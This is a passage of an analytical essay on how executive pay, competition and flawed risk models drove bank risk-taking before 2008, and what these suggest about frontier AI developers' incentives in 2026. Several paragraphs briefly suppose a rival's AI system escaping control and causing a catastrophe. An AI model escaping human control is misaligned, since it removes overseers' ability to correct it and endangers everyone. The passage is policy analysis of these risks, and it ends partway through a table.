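In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) examined the chief executives of 95 large American lenders and investment banks at the end of 2006. The median chief executive held shares and options worth about eight times his pay for that year. He owned 0.4 percent of his bank, or 1.0 percent counting options he could already exercise.

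The 4.1 percent threshold in the example depends on the bonus rate, so it can't be compared directly with those holdings. A bonus of 0.5 percent of profit would lower the threshold to about 0.4 percent. Judging roughly from the sample's averages, a typical bank earned around $190 million in 2006 and paid its chief a cash bonus of about $0.7 million, which is less than half a percent of profit. A typical chief who knew the odds therefore probably owned enough of his bank to prefer the safe trade. The next four executives had less incentive to avoid risk. Their median stake was 0.2 percent, and their cash bonuses averaged 3.2 times their salaries, compared with 1.1 times at companies outside finance.

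If ownership made chief executives careful, the banks whose chief executives had the most to lose should have performed best in the crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured how much each chief executive gained or lost when the bank's share price moved by 1 percent, and compared this with the bank's share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. They adjusted for the bank's size, its share performance in 2006 and its ratio of book value to market value.

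Banks whose chief executives had larger dollar stakes in them did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger, roughly the typical gap between a bank and the average, was associated with a stock return 9.6 percentage points lower and a return on equity 10.5 points lower. The link with stock returns held when the researchers excluded investment banks, but it was not statistically significant when they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank instead of in dollars.

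Bonuses and options, which critics blamed most, did not predict failure. Banks that paid their chief executives large cash bonuses relative to salary had lower returns, but the difference disappeared after Fahlenbrach and Stulz made their adjustments. An option gives its holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price, so the holder gains when the share price rises and can lose no more than the option's value. Banks did not do worse when their chief executives held options that stood to gain more from a volatile share price.

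These results fit the example of the optimist whose shares encourage him to make the risky trade, but they are only correlations among 95 banks. Part of the link may come from the boom itself, because it raised the value of chief executives' shares, and the banks that had gained most from mortgages also had the most value to lose. Adjusting for share returns in 2006 accounts for only the last year of the boom.

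The chief executives' own trades are stronger evidence about what they expected. Fahlenbrach and Stulz matched 88 of them to a database of insiders' trades. In almost every quarter of 2007 and 2008, the chief executives sold around 2 percent of their shares, and new grants roughly offset the sales. More than three-quarters reported no sales. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for reported contracts that would have protected a chief executive against a falling share price, and found none. By the end of 2008, the average chief executive had lost $31.5 million on his shares and the median had lost $5.1 million. At the end of 2006, James Cayne of Bear Stearns held shares and options worth $1,062 million and Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers held $911.5 million. Like the securitisation staff who were buying second homes, the chief executives acted as though they expected the good years to last.

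### What the executives had already taken out

Holding shares until the end shows that an executive did not expect a collapse in 2008. His pay could still have given him a reason to run a small chance of disaster every year, because he had already collected several years of rewards by the time the collapse came.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, added up those rewards for the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman Brothers. They used the firms' regulatory filings for 2000 to 2008 and left out salaries. The table gives their figures in millions of 2009 dollars, plus the difference between the last two totals for each group.

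| | Bear Stearns chief | Bear Stearns, next four | Lehman chief | Lehman, next four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 88 | 239 | 62 | 102 |
| Net sales of shares | 289 | 817 | 461 | 389 |
| Shares left after the crash | 12 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 388 | 1,074 | 523 | 492 |
| Value of holdings in 2000 | 360 | 438 | 301 | 300 |
| Difference | 28 | 636 | 222 | 191 |

The top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman received about $1.4 billion and $1 billion respectively, although people who held either firm's shares throughout lost most of their money. Both firms made executives wait about five years before selling most share awards. But these executives had served for so long that they could sell an older award every year, and both teams sold shares every year. Neither firm's contracts required anyone to return a bonus. Bear Stearns paid its top executives no bonuses for 2007, but Lehman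 did, and its board's pay committee cited "maintaining the Firm's strong risk controls" as one reason.

Nearly all of the Bear Stearns team's net gain went to the four executives below Cayne, who ran the firm. Cayne ended only $28 million ahead of what his holdings had been worth in 2000. In March 2008 he sold his last 5.6 million shares for $61 million. Those shares had been worth $963 million fourteen months earlier. If pay encouraged recklessness at Bear Stearns, it rewarded the other four executives far more than it rewarded him.

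Bebchuk and colleagues rightly argue that the losses of 2008 cannot rule out pay as a cause of the risk-taking. They accept that the executives did not see the collapse coming, and that their figures do not prove that pay changed any decision. An executive who saw no danger would have behaved the same way under any pay scheme.

Bhagat and Bolton argued that pay did lead to excessive risk. They followed the chief executives of 14 of the largest American financial institutions, including AIG and the mortgage lender Countrywide, from 2000 to 2008. The executives bought their own companies' shares 73 times, for $36 million, and sold 2,048 times, for $3,467 million. The researchers calculated that the executives received $2,662 million in cash, including salaries and bonuses, after subtracting the cost of buying shares and exercising options. They lost $2,013 million on their shares in 2008, which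 left them $649 million ahead.

The result depends on the starting year. The chief executives had a net gain of only about $52 million if the count starts in 2002, and a net loss of $412 million if it starts in 2004. Bhagat and Bolton prefer the longer period because banks began to issue many more subprime securities around 2000. But most of the loans that ruined the banks date from 2005 and 2006, so the period from 2004 probably better matches when the decisive choices were made. Even in that period, the chief executives received $1.6 billion in cash.

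Whether Lehman's chief, Fuld, came out ahead depends on the baseline. Bebchuk and colleagues' figures put him $222 million ahead, comparing what he took out with the value of his holdings in 2000. Bhagat and Bolton put him $311 million behind, comparing what he took out with what he lost during 2008. Neither comparison shows whether he had an incentive to take risks, which depends on whether he could have expected to do better from a risky strategy than from a cautious one when he made the choice.

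To test whether these chiefs had known about the risk or misjudged it, Bhagat and Bolton also compared their share sales with those of chiefs at 49 smaller institutions that later received government rescue money and 37 that received none. The median chief at the 14 largest firms sold shares worth 59.7 percent of what he had held in 2000, compared with 17.6 percent at the later recipients and 4.0 percent at the institutions that received none. The researchers take this as evidence that the chiefs of the largest firms knew about the risk.

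That inference is weak. As Bhagat and Bolton acknowledge, an executive whose job and savings both depend on one company has an ordinary reason to sell some shares, and an executive who is paid in shares has to sell them to get cash. The largest firms may have paid more of their wages in shares. A sincere optimist who sold some of his shares every year could also have made money overall, so a net gain does not show what he believed.

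### Whether risk caused the pay

The firms that failed did tend to pay unusually well, which many people took as proof that high pay had caused the risk. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015), in *Yesterday’s Heroes*, argue that the cause may run the other way. (Ing-Haw Cheng, the first of the three, also co-wrote the study of securitisation staff's homes.) In their model a firm gives its manager part of the company so that he will work hard, and it must then pay him enough to accept the uncertainty:

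required pay = what he could earn elsewhere + the cost of his effort + (γ/2) × β² × σ²

Here β is the fraction of the firm the manager owns, σ² is the variance of the firm's results (the square of their typical swing), and γ measures how much he dislikes risk. Suppose two managers each own 1 percent of their firms. One firm's results typically swing by $100 million a year and the other's by $200 million, so the managers' wealth swings by $1 million and $2 million. The last term grows with the square of the swing, so if the first manager needs an extra $50,000 a year to accept the uncertainty, the second needs $200,000. The riskier firm therefore pays more, even though nobody designed its pay to encourage risk.

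A risky firm could avoid this cost by giving its manager a smaller stake. But Cheng and his co-authors found that top executives' ownership at finance firms barely varied with the firm's risk. The riskier firms also earned more from each dollar of assets, and the researchers suggest that a manager's effort was worth more there, which justified a large stake.

Their data cover 349 American finance firms from 1992 to 2008. They averaged the pay of each firm's top five executives and adjusted it for the firm's size and line of business. Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, Countrywide and AIG paid persistently more than similar firms, while Wells Fargo and Berkshire Hathaway did not. One of their risk measures was beta, which measures how strongly a company's share price moves with the whole stock market. A firm whose beta was one standard deviation higher in one year paid its top executives 0.27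 standard deviations more the next.

To find out whether the high pay or the risk came first, the researchers also measured how risky 260 of the firms were in the year their shares were first available on an exchange, which for half of them was 1987 or earlier. Firms that started out risky still paid more decades later, and pay in 2005 cannot have caused risk in 1987. The correlation was about 0.2, somewhat weaker than the 0.3 or so for the previous year's beta. However, a firm's pay habits may be as old as its riskiness, since unusually high pay persisted from year to year and the pay data begin only in 1992. A firm that had always rewarded risk-taking would therefore look the same in these data as one that merely compensated people for the risk.

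The study by Cheng and colleagues is more convincing as evidence against the popular view that executives had captured their boards and were enriching themselves at shareholders' expense. The researchers found that neither pay nor risk was higher at firms with strong takeover defences or few independent directors, though they say these are imperfect measures of an executive's power. Large institutional investors, the shareholders best able to influence pay, held larger stakes in the risky, high-paying firms. In Tuck School of Business' *Did Excessive Pay Contribute to the Financial Crisis?*, Cheng says that he and his colleagues doubted the common belief that giving shareholders more say on pay could prevent another crisis.

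Whichever side of the dispute is right, the top executives had large rewards that later losses could not take away, and they kept enough shares to lose fortunes in a crash they did not expect. The dispute gives little support to the idea that the banks would have been safer if their chiefs' pay had followed shareholders' interests more closely. If shareholders were also too optimistic, closer alignment would only have given the chiefs more reason to act on that optimism.

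Much less is known about the people who built and traded the mortgage securities. Their jobs fit the bonus example best, because a trader can earn a percentage of a measurable profit while owning a negligible part of the bank. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no link between the incentives of the four executives below the chief executive and a bank's performance, but their data did not cover lower-ranking employees. Pay may have caused harm at those lower levels, or by leading banks to promote people whose risky trades had not yet gone wrong.

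### What shares do to the choices of AI builders

Frontier AI developers also pay people in shares, and those shares are becoming easier to sell. SpaceX, which now owns the maker of the Grok models, went public earlier in 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (December 2025) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI might file for a listing as early as the second half of 2026. Anthropic provides the most detailed evidence because it published a prospectus for a Nasdaq listing in the autumn of 2026.

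According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of Anthropic's seven founders held roughly 240 million shares and planned to sell about 3.4 million of them in the listing. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* gives a price range of $70 to $78 a share. At $74, each founder would receive about $250 million in cash and keep shares worth more than $17 billion. Those shares would be about 1.3 percent of the company, close to the median bank chief's 1.0 percent. Each founder would sell only 1.4 percent of their shares, so nearly all of their stake would still depend on how the company fares.

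Staff can sell sooner and on a larger scale. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that up to 316 million shares could become available for sale on the first trading day, and about 1.6 billion within 76 days. These shares belong to employees, former employees, officers and certain other shareholders, but not to the founders. At $74 a share, the 1.6 billion shares would be worth almost $120 billion. Some people will therefore have taken their gains before anyone knows whether the technology they built is safe, so the comparison with bankers holds on this point.

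The comparison with AI developers is weaker for yearly bonuses. A trader's bonus depends on a profit the bank can measure within the year, but training an AI model produces no such figure. Anthropic has also had little profit to share. It made an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports a further operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, despite a small profit in the second quarter. An employee gains when investors value the company's future more highly, which is closer to Bhagat and Bolton's example than to the trader's bonus.

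Their example works only if investors know less about the danger than the managers do. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that AI could lead to new bioweapons and develop beyond what humans can "understand and control", so it is not hiding the possibility. But the warning gives no probability, so investors cannot work out from it how much less to pay for the shares, and the managers may not know the probability either.

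Cheng and his co-authors see shareholder pressure as a cause of the risks at banks. That pressure is less direct at Anthropic. According to Financial Express, one special share gives the founders a combined 50.1 percent of the votes, and another lets a trust appoint most of the board. Outside investors therefore cannot outvote the founders, but the company still needs their money.

Whether a founder's shares make him careful depends on the kind of disaster. If someone used an AI model to kill thousands of people, lawsuits and new laws would probably make the company's share price collapse. A founder with $17 billion in shares would lose a great deal, while an employee who had already sold his would lose nothing from the fall. Like a bank chief's stake, the founder's shares give him a reason to be careful if he thinks such an attack is likely enough, but to take the risk if he thinks it is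 very unlikely.

If the disaster kills everyone, the founder's shares become worthless along with all other money, but he is no worse off than if he had never owned them, because he dies either way. For this one kind of disaster, his shares act like the trader's bonus, because they add to what he gains if things go well but not to what he loses if they go badly.

An AI founder has a restraint that neither the trader nor any bank chief had, because he would die in an AI catastrophe too. This is the best reason to doubt that AI builders would knowingly gamble for money. But fear of dying restrains a person only as much as he believes in the danger. A founder who thinks his company's work adds a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe may treat it like the risk of driving to the office. If the true chance is one in 100, neither his pay nor his wish to live will lead him to correct his estimate.

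Some AI leaders also have less to gain personally than their shareholdings suggest. Dario Amodei has written that all of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Such a pledge reduces a founder's own gains and losses from his shares by the same proportion, so it does not change which choice pays him better. It makes money matter less relative to his other motives, unless he values what the donations would achieve as much as spending the money himself. Sam Altman, who told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, is a more direct problem for an explanation based on pay. If a leader with no shares takes much the same risks as founders with billions of dollars in shares, something other than pay must account for much of what they do.

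## How competition kept banks in the market, and whether AI developers face the same pressure

Competition can push leaders into risks that their own pay gives them little reason to take. Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup, is the banker people quote most often on this. In July 2007 he told the *Financial Times* that things would be complicated when the music stopped, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance" (reprinted by CNNMoney). He added that Citigroup was still dancing. Four months later he resigned over losses on mortgage securities, so many people read the remark as an admission that he had seen those losses coming.

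### What Prince was talking about

Prince was speaking of leveraged loans, which banks make to companies that already carry a lot of debt, often so that a private equity firm can buy another company. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the terms of these loans had become loose. Some let the borrower pay interest by taking on more debt, and others dropped the usual rules that limit a company's other borrowing and require it to keep some cash.

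Prince later told the commission that private equity firms were driving very hard bargains because interest rates had been low for so long. He said no bank could credibly back away from the business alone, so he had suggested that regulators tighten lending standards for all the banks at once.

Prince gave a different account of the mortgage securities in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010). He thought that if he had told his head of trading in the spring of 2007 to sell the super-senior tranches because a housing disaster was coming, he would have sounded "like a lunatic", since nobody in the industry expected losses to reach that level. One weekend that autumn, Citigroup's estimate of its losses on those tranches rose from a few hundred million dollars to $8 billion, and he resigned.

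Prince said that he distrusted the buyout loans but kept making them because his rivals did, and that he did not see the danger in the mortgage securities. Both claims suit him, because they blame the whole industry. But if they are true, his dancing remark is good evidence that competition can keep a banker in a market he distrusts, and poor evidence that bankers knew the mortgage securities were dangerous.

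### Why a chief executive might join a boom he distrusts

Raghuram Rajan had described this pressure in his 2005 speech at Jackson Hole. Bankers used to earn plain salaries and worried that frightened depositors would withdraw their money, so they were extremely cautious. *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) argues that modern investment managers have to be paid for their returns, "especially returns relative to their competitors". The IMF's published version of the speech (2015) lists two bad habits that this encourages. Managers take hidden tail risks, which make them look better than their peers in most years, and they herd, buying what their peers buy so as not to fall behind.

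*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that following the herd can make sense for a manager even when his own information favours staying out. According to the summary in *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011), the model assumes that able managers tend to see the same piece of the truth, while poor managers see unrelated noise.

Suppose that half of all managers are able, that two able managers always reach the same view, and that any other pair agrees half the time by chance. Of 1,000 pairs, 250 consist of two able managers and agree, and 375 of the other 750 also agree. An employer who sees only the managers' choices, and assumes that each followed his own view, should estimate a 60 percent chance that the second manager is able if he made the same choice as the first, and a 33 percent chance if he did not. A second manager who doubts the first one's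 choice can therefore protect his reputation by hiding his doubts and copying it. If the investment fails, he can also "share the blame", because employers may conclude that the evidence misled even able managers.

A bank chief deciding whether to join a boom faces a similar choice. Suppose the boom has an 80 percent chance of lasting another year. If he stays out and it continues, there is a 50 percent chance his board will dismiss him for missing it. If he joins and it crashes, the chance is also 50 percent.

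| | Boom continues (80%) | Crash (20%) | Overall chance of dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sits out | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| Joins | 0% | 50% | 10% |

For a bank chief who cares only about keeping his job, joining the boom is the safer choice as long as he thinks a crash is less likely than not. Lehman's analysts gave their meltdown scenario a 5 percent probability, and the historical record of credit booms suggested a figure closer to 40 percent over three years, but such a chief would have joined at either figure. The amount the bank would lose in a crash doesn't affect his choice. If boards are more forgiving when every bank has failed, so that the chance of dismissal after a shared crash is 20 percent, joining is safer until the chance of a crash reaches about 71 percent.

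If a bank chief faces the same choice every year until the crash and always sits out, he has only a one-in-three chance of still being in office when the crash proves him right. Boards will have replaced the other chiefs who sat out, probably with people willing to join. Competition can therefore change who runs the banks as well as what the banks do, and by the end of a boom the chiefs are more likely to believe in it.

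The dismissal rates are invented, and Prince's case shows that making the same mistake as other banks does not always protect an executive's job. He told the commission that Merrill Lynch, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, all run by long-time traders, had made the same mistake as Citigroup. Their mistakes did not save his job, perhaps because, as he recalled, Citigroup did not yet know that other banks had similar problems when he resigned. But Merrill's chief executive left within the same two weeks.

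Competition between banks also can't explain why securitisation staff were buying second homes, since their jobs didn't depend on it. Many people in the business were optimistic as well as under pressure. The pressure left those who had doubts with little reason to act on them.

### How rivals loosened lending

*Credit Booms and Lending Standards* (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2012) provides the best statistical evidence on mortgages. It uses more than 50 million American mortgage applications to measure how often lenders rejected applicants. Lenders became less selective in places where mortgage lending was growing fastest, and safer borrowers did not explain the change. When large new lenders entered a local market, existing lenders also started rejecting fewer applicants, as one would expect if they were afraid of losing business. This is a correlation, and new lenders may have chosen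 places where standards were about to fall anyway.

Competition also weakened checks later in the mortgage chain. Clayton Holdings, which banks paid to inspect samples of the mortgages they were buying, rejected 28 percent of those it reviewed between January 2006 and June 2007. The banks accepted 39 percent of the rejected loans anyway. Some of these may have had strengths that offset their faults, but according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, some lenders put rejected loans into new pools and hoped that nobody would sample them again. A Clayton executive told the commission that rating agencies had admired the firm's data but didn't want it, presumably because using it would have meant lower ratings and less business.

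Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that bought mortgages from lenders, discussed the problem unusually openly. During the boom, Thomas Lund, who ran its business in ordinary home loans, told fellow executives that risk was rising dramatically, citing, among other reasons, worries about a housing bubble. He said they could "stay the course" or "meet the market where the market is". Staying the course would keep credit standards high, but Fannie would lose revenue, market share and the loyalty of important customers. Fannie's biggest supplier, Countrywide, had already loosened its standards and was selling Fannie a shrinking share of its loans.

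Citibank executives told Fannie Mae's board that the company could not keep its existing strategy, and recommended that it guarantee subprime loans and other risky mortgages. Citibank was also the second-largest seller of mortgages to Fannie, so it stood to benefit. The board chose to keep the existing strategy for the time being while preparing to compete, but Fannie was soon buying more risky loans and later adopted a plan to expand in subprime. Profits were good for a while, but the regulator eventually concluded that Fannie's market-share targets had conflicted with prudent risk management.

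Fannie is an imperfect example because it also had government targets for lending to poorer households. The Swiss bank UBS had no such targets. In its 2008 report to shareholders on its losses, UBS said an outside consultant had compared it with its rivals and recommended filling gaps in its product range, including subprime mortgage securities.

Wells Fargo shows that a large bank could hold back. It refused to offer some of the riskiest mortgages, such as those whose monthly payments do not cover the interest, so that the debt grows. In its 2007 annual report, it estimated that it had lost 2 to 4 percent of the market in 2006 as a result, or $60 billion to $120 billion of new loans. The bank still survived, and at the end of 2008 it was able to buy a failing rival, Wachovia. However, its main business was taking deposits and lending, and a firm that depended on trading profits would have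 found it harder to hold back.

### What AI developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

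This is the closest AI counterpart to Fannie Mae's decision. If every company promised to pause only when well ahead, and they were all close together, none of them would have to pause, however dangerous the models became. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that Jack Clark reproduced. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one. One signatory warned that a slowdown would work only if it was international and that a bad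 version could make things worse.

By August the race among AI developers seemed to have paused on its own. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the lull to a Formula One race under a yellow flag, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He noted that the comparison is flawed because the AI companies had no formal agreement.

Amodei then published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. He called for the companies to host outside evaluators, for industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and for cooperation between countries. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted "Dario is right".

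Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and noted that Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

Agreement that everyone should slow down did not lead all AI developers to do so. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as in the previous year. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI had paused some training over the summer and shelved one release, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

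On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay, that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic was moving well over a hundred staff to work such as safety, monitoring and compliance. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models. If its closest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay equals almost half its lead.

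The delay is the best evidence that a frontier AI developer can slow down alone, and it came less than two weeks after Anthropic listed its shares. But Google and OpenAI made their November releases before the announcement, so those releases don't show how rivals will respond to it. The response will become clearer in 2027.

Amodei's proposals give a rough idea of how much competition restrains him. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model work on research into future models, except for safety research. He wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. That is about as long as the usual gap between American companies, so a company that waited that long alone could lose its whole lead.

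### Whether it is the same pressure

AI developers are judged against their rivals at least as closely as banks were. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November, it said the model ranked first on a public index of coding ability. A company that falls behind may lose customers and researchers and find it harder to raise money for its next model.

However, some AI leaders face a much weaker threat of dismissal than bank chiefs did. Anthropic's founders together hold a majority of the votes in their company, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, so shareholders can't easily replace them for missing a boom. The founders' control may help explain how Anthropic could announce a delay so soon after its listing.

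AI developers would also find it harder than banks did to share the blame for a disaster. Banks with large mortgage holdings lost money together, so each chief executive could point to the others. If someone used an AI model to make a bioweapon, the public would want to know whose model it was. A developer that expects to be blamed alone has a stronger reason to be careful than a bank that expects to share the blame. That reason would not apply to a loss of control that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to assign blame.

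On the other hand, holding back made more sense for a bank than it does for an AI company. Wells Fargo lost market share for a few years and then bought a competitor after the crash. An AI company that holds back would suffer along with everyone else if a rival's system escaped control and caused a catastrophe. If things go well, it may still be unable to catch up, because a lead of a few months could keep growing if AI systems soon do most of the research on their successors. Both risks make it less attractive for a company to hold back alone, and more valuable for all of them to hold back together.

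### Whether it helps to name the trap

Bankers rarely discussed this pressure in public except in remarks like Prince's, while AI leaders write long essays about it and ask for rules that would bind them too. If Prince's account is right, however, he also understood the pressure, asked regulators to tighten standards for everyone, and kept lending in the meantime. Even a chief executive who knows the exact odds in the table is more likely to keep his job by joining in.

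The industries differ more in their attitudes to regulation. When American regulators proposed guidance on risky mortgages, the American Bankers Association complained that it overstated the danger. Amodei is asking for a law because he thinks voluntary promises will not be enough. OpenAI has proposed limits of its own, and thezvi reports in *AI #196* that it has also suggested tracking the pace of progress by measuring how well its models predict text.

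Some observers doubt the motives behind the calls to slow down. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, argues that they have more to do with how the companies make money. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, says that rules made for companies with many lawyers would let incumbents shut out newcomers. Both may be partly right, but a rule can help the companies that propose it and still reduce the danger. Their motive therefore matters less than whether the rule would slow them too.

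Even sincere support for a rule may not produce one that works. Mortgage lenders could choose between regulators, and Countrywide moved to one that its own briefing paper described as less intrusive. Federal Reserve officials worried that tighter rules for their banks would give an advantage to lenders they did not regulate. Countries face a similar problem with AI. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and a president who does not want to slow down can argue, as the Federal Reserve's officials did, that tighter rules would help competitors the rules do not cover.

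Citigroup's buyout lending looked like confidence, but it was partly motivated by fear of being left out. An AI company's spending of tens of billions of dollars on its next model is similarly weak evidence that its leaders think they can control the model.

### The argument about a less careful rival

Bankers could say that if they refused to make a loan, someone else would make it. AI leaders can also make this argument about their technology, and they can add that the world is safer if they are the ones who build it. Few bankers could have made a similar safety argument, such as claiming that Citigroup protected the public by making buyout loans before Lehman did.

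AI developers' argument for staying in the race is strongest when the leading companies are close together. If one of them quits, the most advanced systems arrive a few months later at most, so the danger hardly changes, but the world loses whatever that company was doing better than the others. A careful company at the frontier can study dangers that appear only in the most capable models. It can show that a safeguard is affordable, which makes it harder for rivals to refuse it. It can also use part of its lead for safety work, as Anthropic says it is doing with its six-week delay.

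Every competitor can make this argument. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control advanced AI. Several senior OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted a company more focused on safety. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 after criticising both OpenAI and Google. Each time, people who were worried about the existing companies started another competitor.

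Suppose that five companies each think their care lowers the chance of catastrophe by three percentage points, while their presence raises it by two because everyone hurries more. Each expects to make the world one point safer, so all five stay. If only one of them is really more careful than whoever would take its place, together they raise the risk by seven points. The other four are wrong, but a company can't tell from its own point of view whether it is one of them.

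The argument also sets no level of risk at which a company should stop. If a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is acceptable because a rival would make it 12 percent, then a 60 percent chance is acceptable if the rival would make it 62 percent. Whether to continue depends on a comparison with rivals, regardless of the size of the disaster, as the bank chief's chance of dismissal did.

None of this shows that the argument is false for every company, since one of the five in the example is right. But if a company believes the argument, it should be willing to accept a binding limit on everyone, because that would restrain the careless rival directly. It should also be able to say in advance what level of danger would make it stop even if others continued. Amodei's proposed law would meet the first condition. Anthropic's original pause pledge came close to meeting the second, but the company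 gave up that pledge in February.

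## How risk models made disaster look almost impossible, and what AI safety evaluations can miss

A promise to stop at a certain level of danger is useful only if someone can measure that danger. Before 2008, large banks thought they could measure theirs. Each day their staff estimated how much the bank might lose, and executives and regulators relied on the estimate.

### What Value at Risk leaves out

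The figure was Value at Risk (VaR), the loss that a bank expects its portfolio not to exceed on a set share of days, such as 99 in 100. In one common method, the bank calculates what its current holdings would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days, or about two years. Its 99 percent VaR is the loss they would have exceeded on only five of those days.

VaR does not measure how large the losses were on those five days. A bank that lost between $11 million and $15 million on each of them would have the same VaR as one that lost $11 million on four of them and $2 billion on the fifth.

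This method also leaves out anything that did not happen during the two years. Suppose a bank sells insurance against a disaster that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening on any trading day, or about once every four years, and earns a small premium on all the other days. There is a 61 percent chance that the last 500 days include no such disaster. Even if they include one, it falls among the five worst days, which VaR excludes. The bank therefore reports a VaR of zero for this business, whether the disaster would cost it $10 million or $10 billion.

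Super-senior tranches were a business of this kind. In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) describe investors in the senior tranches of CDOs as selling insurance against a severe economic downturn. The tranches paid a little interest every year and would lose money only in such a downturn, so data from ordinary years made them look almost riskless.

Many risk models also assumed that gains and losses follow a bell curve, in which very large moves are extremely rare. In August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable funds that trade shares by computer lost between 5 and 30 percent within weeks. Khandani and Lo quote David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, who explained at the time that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

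A standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical daily move. If daily moves follow a bell curve, a loss of 7 standard deviations should happen about once in three billion years. *How unlucky is 25 sigma* puts the wait for a 25-standard-deviation day at a number of years with about 135 zeros. Bad luck can't explain one such day, let alone several in a row. Even someone who had seen only a one-in-a-million chance that the bell curve was wrong should have been practically certain it was wrong after a single such day.

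Viniar was talking about share trading, so his remark does not explain the mortgage losses. But it shows how easily a senior banker could describe a model's failure as an extraordinary market event.

### Why it matters whether loans fail together

For mortgage securities, the most important assumption was about correlation, meaning how strongly loans tend to default together. In a pool of 100 loans, each with a 5 percent chance of defaulting this year, an investor might lose money only if more than 15 default. If the loans default independently, as when one borrower falls ill and another gets divorced, the chance of more than 15 defaults is about 4 in 100,000.

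Now suppose that there is a 10 percent chance of a bad year, in which 32 percent of loans default, and that 2 percent default in any other year. The average default rate is still 5 percent, because 10 percent of 32 is 3.2 and 90 percent of 2 is 1.8. But more than 15 loans will almost certainly default in a bad year, so the investor's chance of losing money is now about 1 in 10. That is more than 2,500 times what it was before, even though the average loan is no more likely to default.

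The rating agency Fitch estimated from historical data that about 0.02 percent of AAA bonds default each year. The investor's claim would easily earn an AAA rating if the loans were independent. In the second case it would default about as often as bonds rated between CCC and CC, near the bottom of the scale.

Analysts usually handled correlation with a family of models called the Gaussian copula. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, explain that these models estimate the probabilities of different losses on a pool of loans or bonds. In a simple version, a computer gives every loan a score:

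score = √ρ × (state of the economy) + √(1 − ρ) × (the loan's own luck)

The computer draws random numbers from a bell curve, one for the state of the economy, which all the loans share, and one for each loan's own luck. A loan defaults if its score, which combines the two numbers, falls below a cut-off that the analyst sets so that each loan defaults 5 percent of the time. The computer repeats this many thousands of times and counts how often the losses reach each tranche.

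The correlation, ρ, determines how much the shared number matters. Loans default independently when ρ is zero, and they all default or survive together when it is one. In a very large pool with a 5 percent default rate, the chance that more than 15 percent of the loans default is about 0.2 percent if ρ is 0.05, 2 percent if it is 0.1, and 5 percent if it is 0.2. An analyst would need many years of data, including some bad years, to tell which of these values is right, and large-scale subprime lending was too new to provide that.

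### How small errors destroyed top ratings

Coval and his co-authors ran a simulation to find out how much such errors matter. They created 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5 percent chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half their money on any bond that defaulted. They set the correlation between defaults at 20 percent for bonds in the same pool and zero for bonds in different pools. They divided each pool into three slices. The bottom slice took losses up to 6 percent of the pool, the middle slice took losses from 6 to 12 percent, and the top slice took the rest.

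They also put the 40 middle slices into a second-layer CDO and divided it at the same points. They then changed one assumption at a time and rated the slices again. The table shows some of their results, without the plus and minus signs that agencies add to ratings.

| | Starting assumptions | Default rate 7.5% | Default rate 10% | Default rate 12.5% | Correlation 40% |
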